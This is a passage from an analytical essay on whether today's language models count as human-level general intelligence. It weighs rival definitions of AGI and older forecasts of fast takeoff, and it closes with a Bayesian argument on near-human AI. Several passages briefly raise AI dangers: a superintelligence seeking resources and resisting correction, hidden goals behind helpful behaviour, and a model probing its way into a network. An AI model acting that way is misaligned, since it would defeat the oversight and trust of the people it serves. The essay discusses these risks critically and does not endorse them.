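- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think the leading models have met the first two standards. They don't require the third for general intelligence, because very few people meet it. They also don't require perfection, mastery of every task, or a mind that works like a human one. People can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but we still consider them intelligent. Chen and colleagues see no reason to require a body either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. Nor do they think making things up disqualifies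 models, since people have false memories.

Chen and colleagues are right that critics often ask more of a model than of any person, and that people confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. Their evidence for the first level is odder. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The judges must therefore have been responding to something other than how closely the model resembled a real person, such as an expectation of how people chat.

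The argument is weakest where it moves from test results to general intelligence. Olympiad gold is good evidence about a teenager's general intelligence because abilities go together in people, and anyone who can win a medal can also remember next week what she learned today. A model can win one without that ability, so the medal is weaker evidence about its other abilities. Judging models exactly as we judge people therefore reintroduces a version of the single scale. One published reply to the comment objected to the comparison for a different reason. It argued that people are a natural phenomenon from which we get the idea of intelligence, whereas engineers designed language models and know their operating principles.

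*A Definition of AGI* reached the opposite verdict on GPT-5, which scored 57% against an educated adult's 100%. The two sides hardly disagree about what models can do. Hendrycks and colleagues deduct a tenth of the total score for the inability to store new memories, while Chen and colleagues object that industry leaders demand abilities, such as instant learning, that nobody requires of individual people. But people do expect one another to learn over weeks, and a worker who couldn't would have great difficulty keeping most jobs.

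Better measurements probably won't bring the two verdicts together, as they should if human level were a single point, because the disagreement is over which missing abilities disqualify a system. That depends on what the system is for. Memory should matter a great deal in deciding whether to use a model as an employee, but other things should matter in deciding whether to give it access to a bank's network.

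### Myths older than the technology

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, think the question is a mistake. Their *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, traces today's debates to 1990s science fiction, and above all to Vinge. In his story, AI quickly goes from human level to superintelligence with its own aims, and people are then either destroyed or made into gods. Farrell and Shalizi say that such myths are at least twenty years older than language models, which began as an improvement in machine translation. They add that many people who build and fund AI believed the myths and planned their businesses around them.

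Farrell and Shalizi's alternative develops *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), an article they wrote with two colleagues for the journal *Science*. The article called talk of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and grouped the models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies. Each works through what Farrell and Shalizi call a coarse-graining, a summary that keeps some features of a complicated world and discards the rest. Prices and censuses are examples, and a language model is a very large coarse-graining made from text.

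On this account, unevenness is expected, because training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. The model's output may not show which kind of situation it is handling. The account also shows why it is strange to place all intelligence on a single line from mouse to Einstein. A stock market takes in more information than Einstein ever did, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is cleverer than he was.

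The origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Good's 1965 argument is older than anything Vinge wrote in the 1990s, and readers can examine its steps without knowing any science fiction. Yudkowsky was open about science fiction's influence on him, including the idea of a computer the size of Jupiter, which he first came across at the age of twelve. He thought the genre helped people imagine minds other than their own, but admitted that drawing conclusions from it was a fallacy. The age of the forecasts still matters, because the forecasters had never seen a machine whose abilities were broad but uneven, and Yudkowsky's explanation of his mistake suggests that they found such a machine hard to imagine.

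The claim that models aren't agents has also become harder to defend. With the right tools, a language model can try a second way into a network after the first one fails, which a library doesn't do. Farrell and Shalizi could answer that bureaucracies also act without intentions, and that people have always been too quick to treat them as persons. But they would then be conceding that a system can act effectively without being a person, which is most of what the forecasts of a dangerous optimiser depended on.

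### How far the end-state reply works

The end-state reply is that the earlier forecasts described mature superintelligence, so present models can't test them. This reply is strongest for forecasts about an AI's goals. Soares argues that a model's helpfulness doesn't show what it cares about. As a parallel from evolution, he told Clearer Thinking that early humans had plenty of children, but that this didn't show whether they cared about having descendants or would one day invent birth control.

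That defence doesn't apply to the four premises, because rival views of the path to superintelligence lead to different predictions about the present. The premise that all fields form a single scale was about that path. It hardly matters for a mature superintelligence, which would be far above people in practically every field, but it was important to the prediction that AI would pass people in every field at once. Today's language models are already evidence against that prediction.

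The premise that the human range is short has two parts. The first is that intelligence far above Einstein's is possible, and today's language models provide no evidence for or against it. The second is that AI will need little time to get from the bottom of the range to the top. The record on this is mixed, since AI took decades in chess and a few years in mathematics.

The argument that steady progress won't slow down at human level hardly needs defending for abilities where models have already passed specialists. For whole jobs, its defenders would have to explain why agents that finish some work faster than any professional still need supervision for the rest. The last gaps may close suddenly, as a defender could say, but that is a new forecast, because Bostrom's didn't include a long delay just short of human level.

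The size of the update depends on how likely the evidence was under each view. Suppose several years of uneven, near-human systems had a 10% chance under the view that AI passes through human level quickly, and a 50% chance under the rival view. The evidence is then five times as likely under the rival view, so someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of a quick passage from 50% to about 17%. Someone who had favoured a quick passage by four to one would go from 80% to about 44%.

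A believer might object that the right figure was 40%, not 10%, in which case even odds would only move to four to five. Nobody wrote down a number in advance, but Yudkowsky said in an interview that he hadn't really been picturing a near-human period, so he is unlikely to have given it 40%. But he was describing a failure to imagine this period, and his arguments may have allowed for more of it than he did. The unevenness of the models and the length of the near-human period are also partly the same fact, so updating separately on each would count some of the evidence twice.

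A long period near human level is evidence only against the forecast that AI would pass through that level quickly. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 80% likely to arrive eventually, whether AI passes people quickly or slowly, has no reason to change that estimate. The long period is also not evidence about whether a superintelligence could have any possible goal, or whether it would seek resources and resist correction. A takeoff could still begin once AI is better than people at AI research, which is where Yudkowsky now places its start.

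Yudkowsky's argument that people are nowhere near the limit of intelligence can also be judged on its own. He argued that evolution shaped the brain for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, so it was remarkable that Einstein could use one to do physics. Trillions of synapses fire when a person multiplies two three-digit numbers, yet many people still need paper. If an important insight takes five minutes, a mind that slept eight hours a night and wasted no time could have 5,760 of them in a month. That figure is as much a joke as an estimate, since insights depend on earlier work and often on experiments, which can't be rushed. But the argument from evolution seems sound, and a language model's inability to remember last week is no reason to think that Einstein was close to the best a mind can be.
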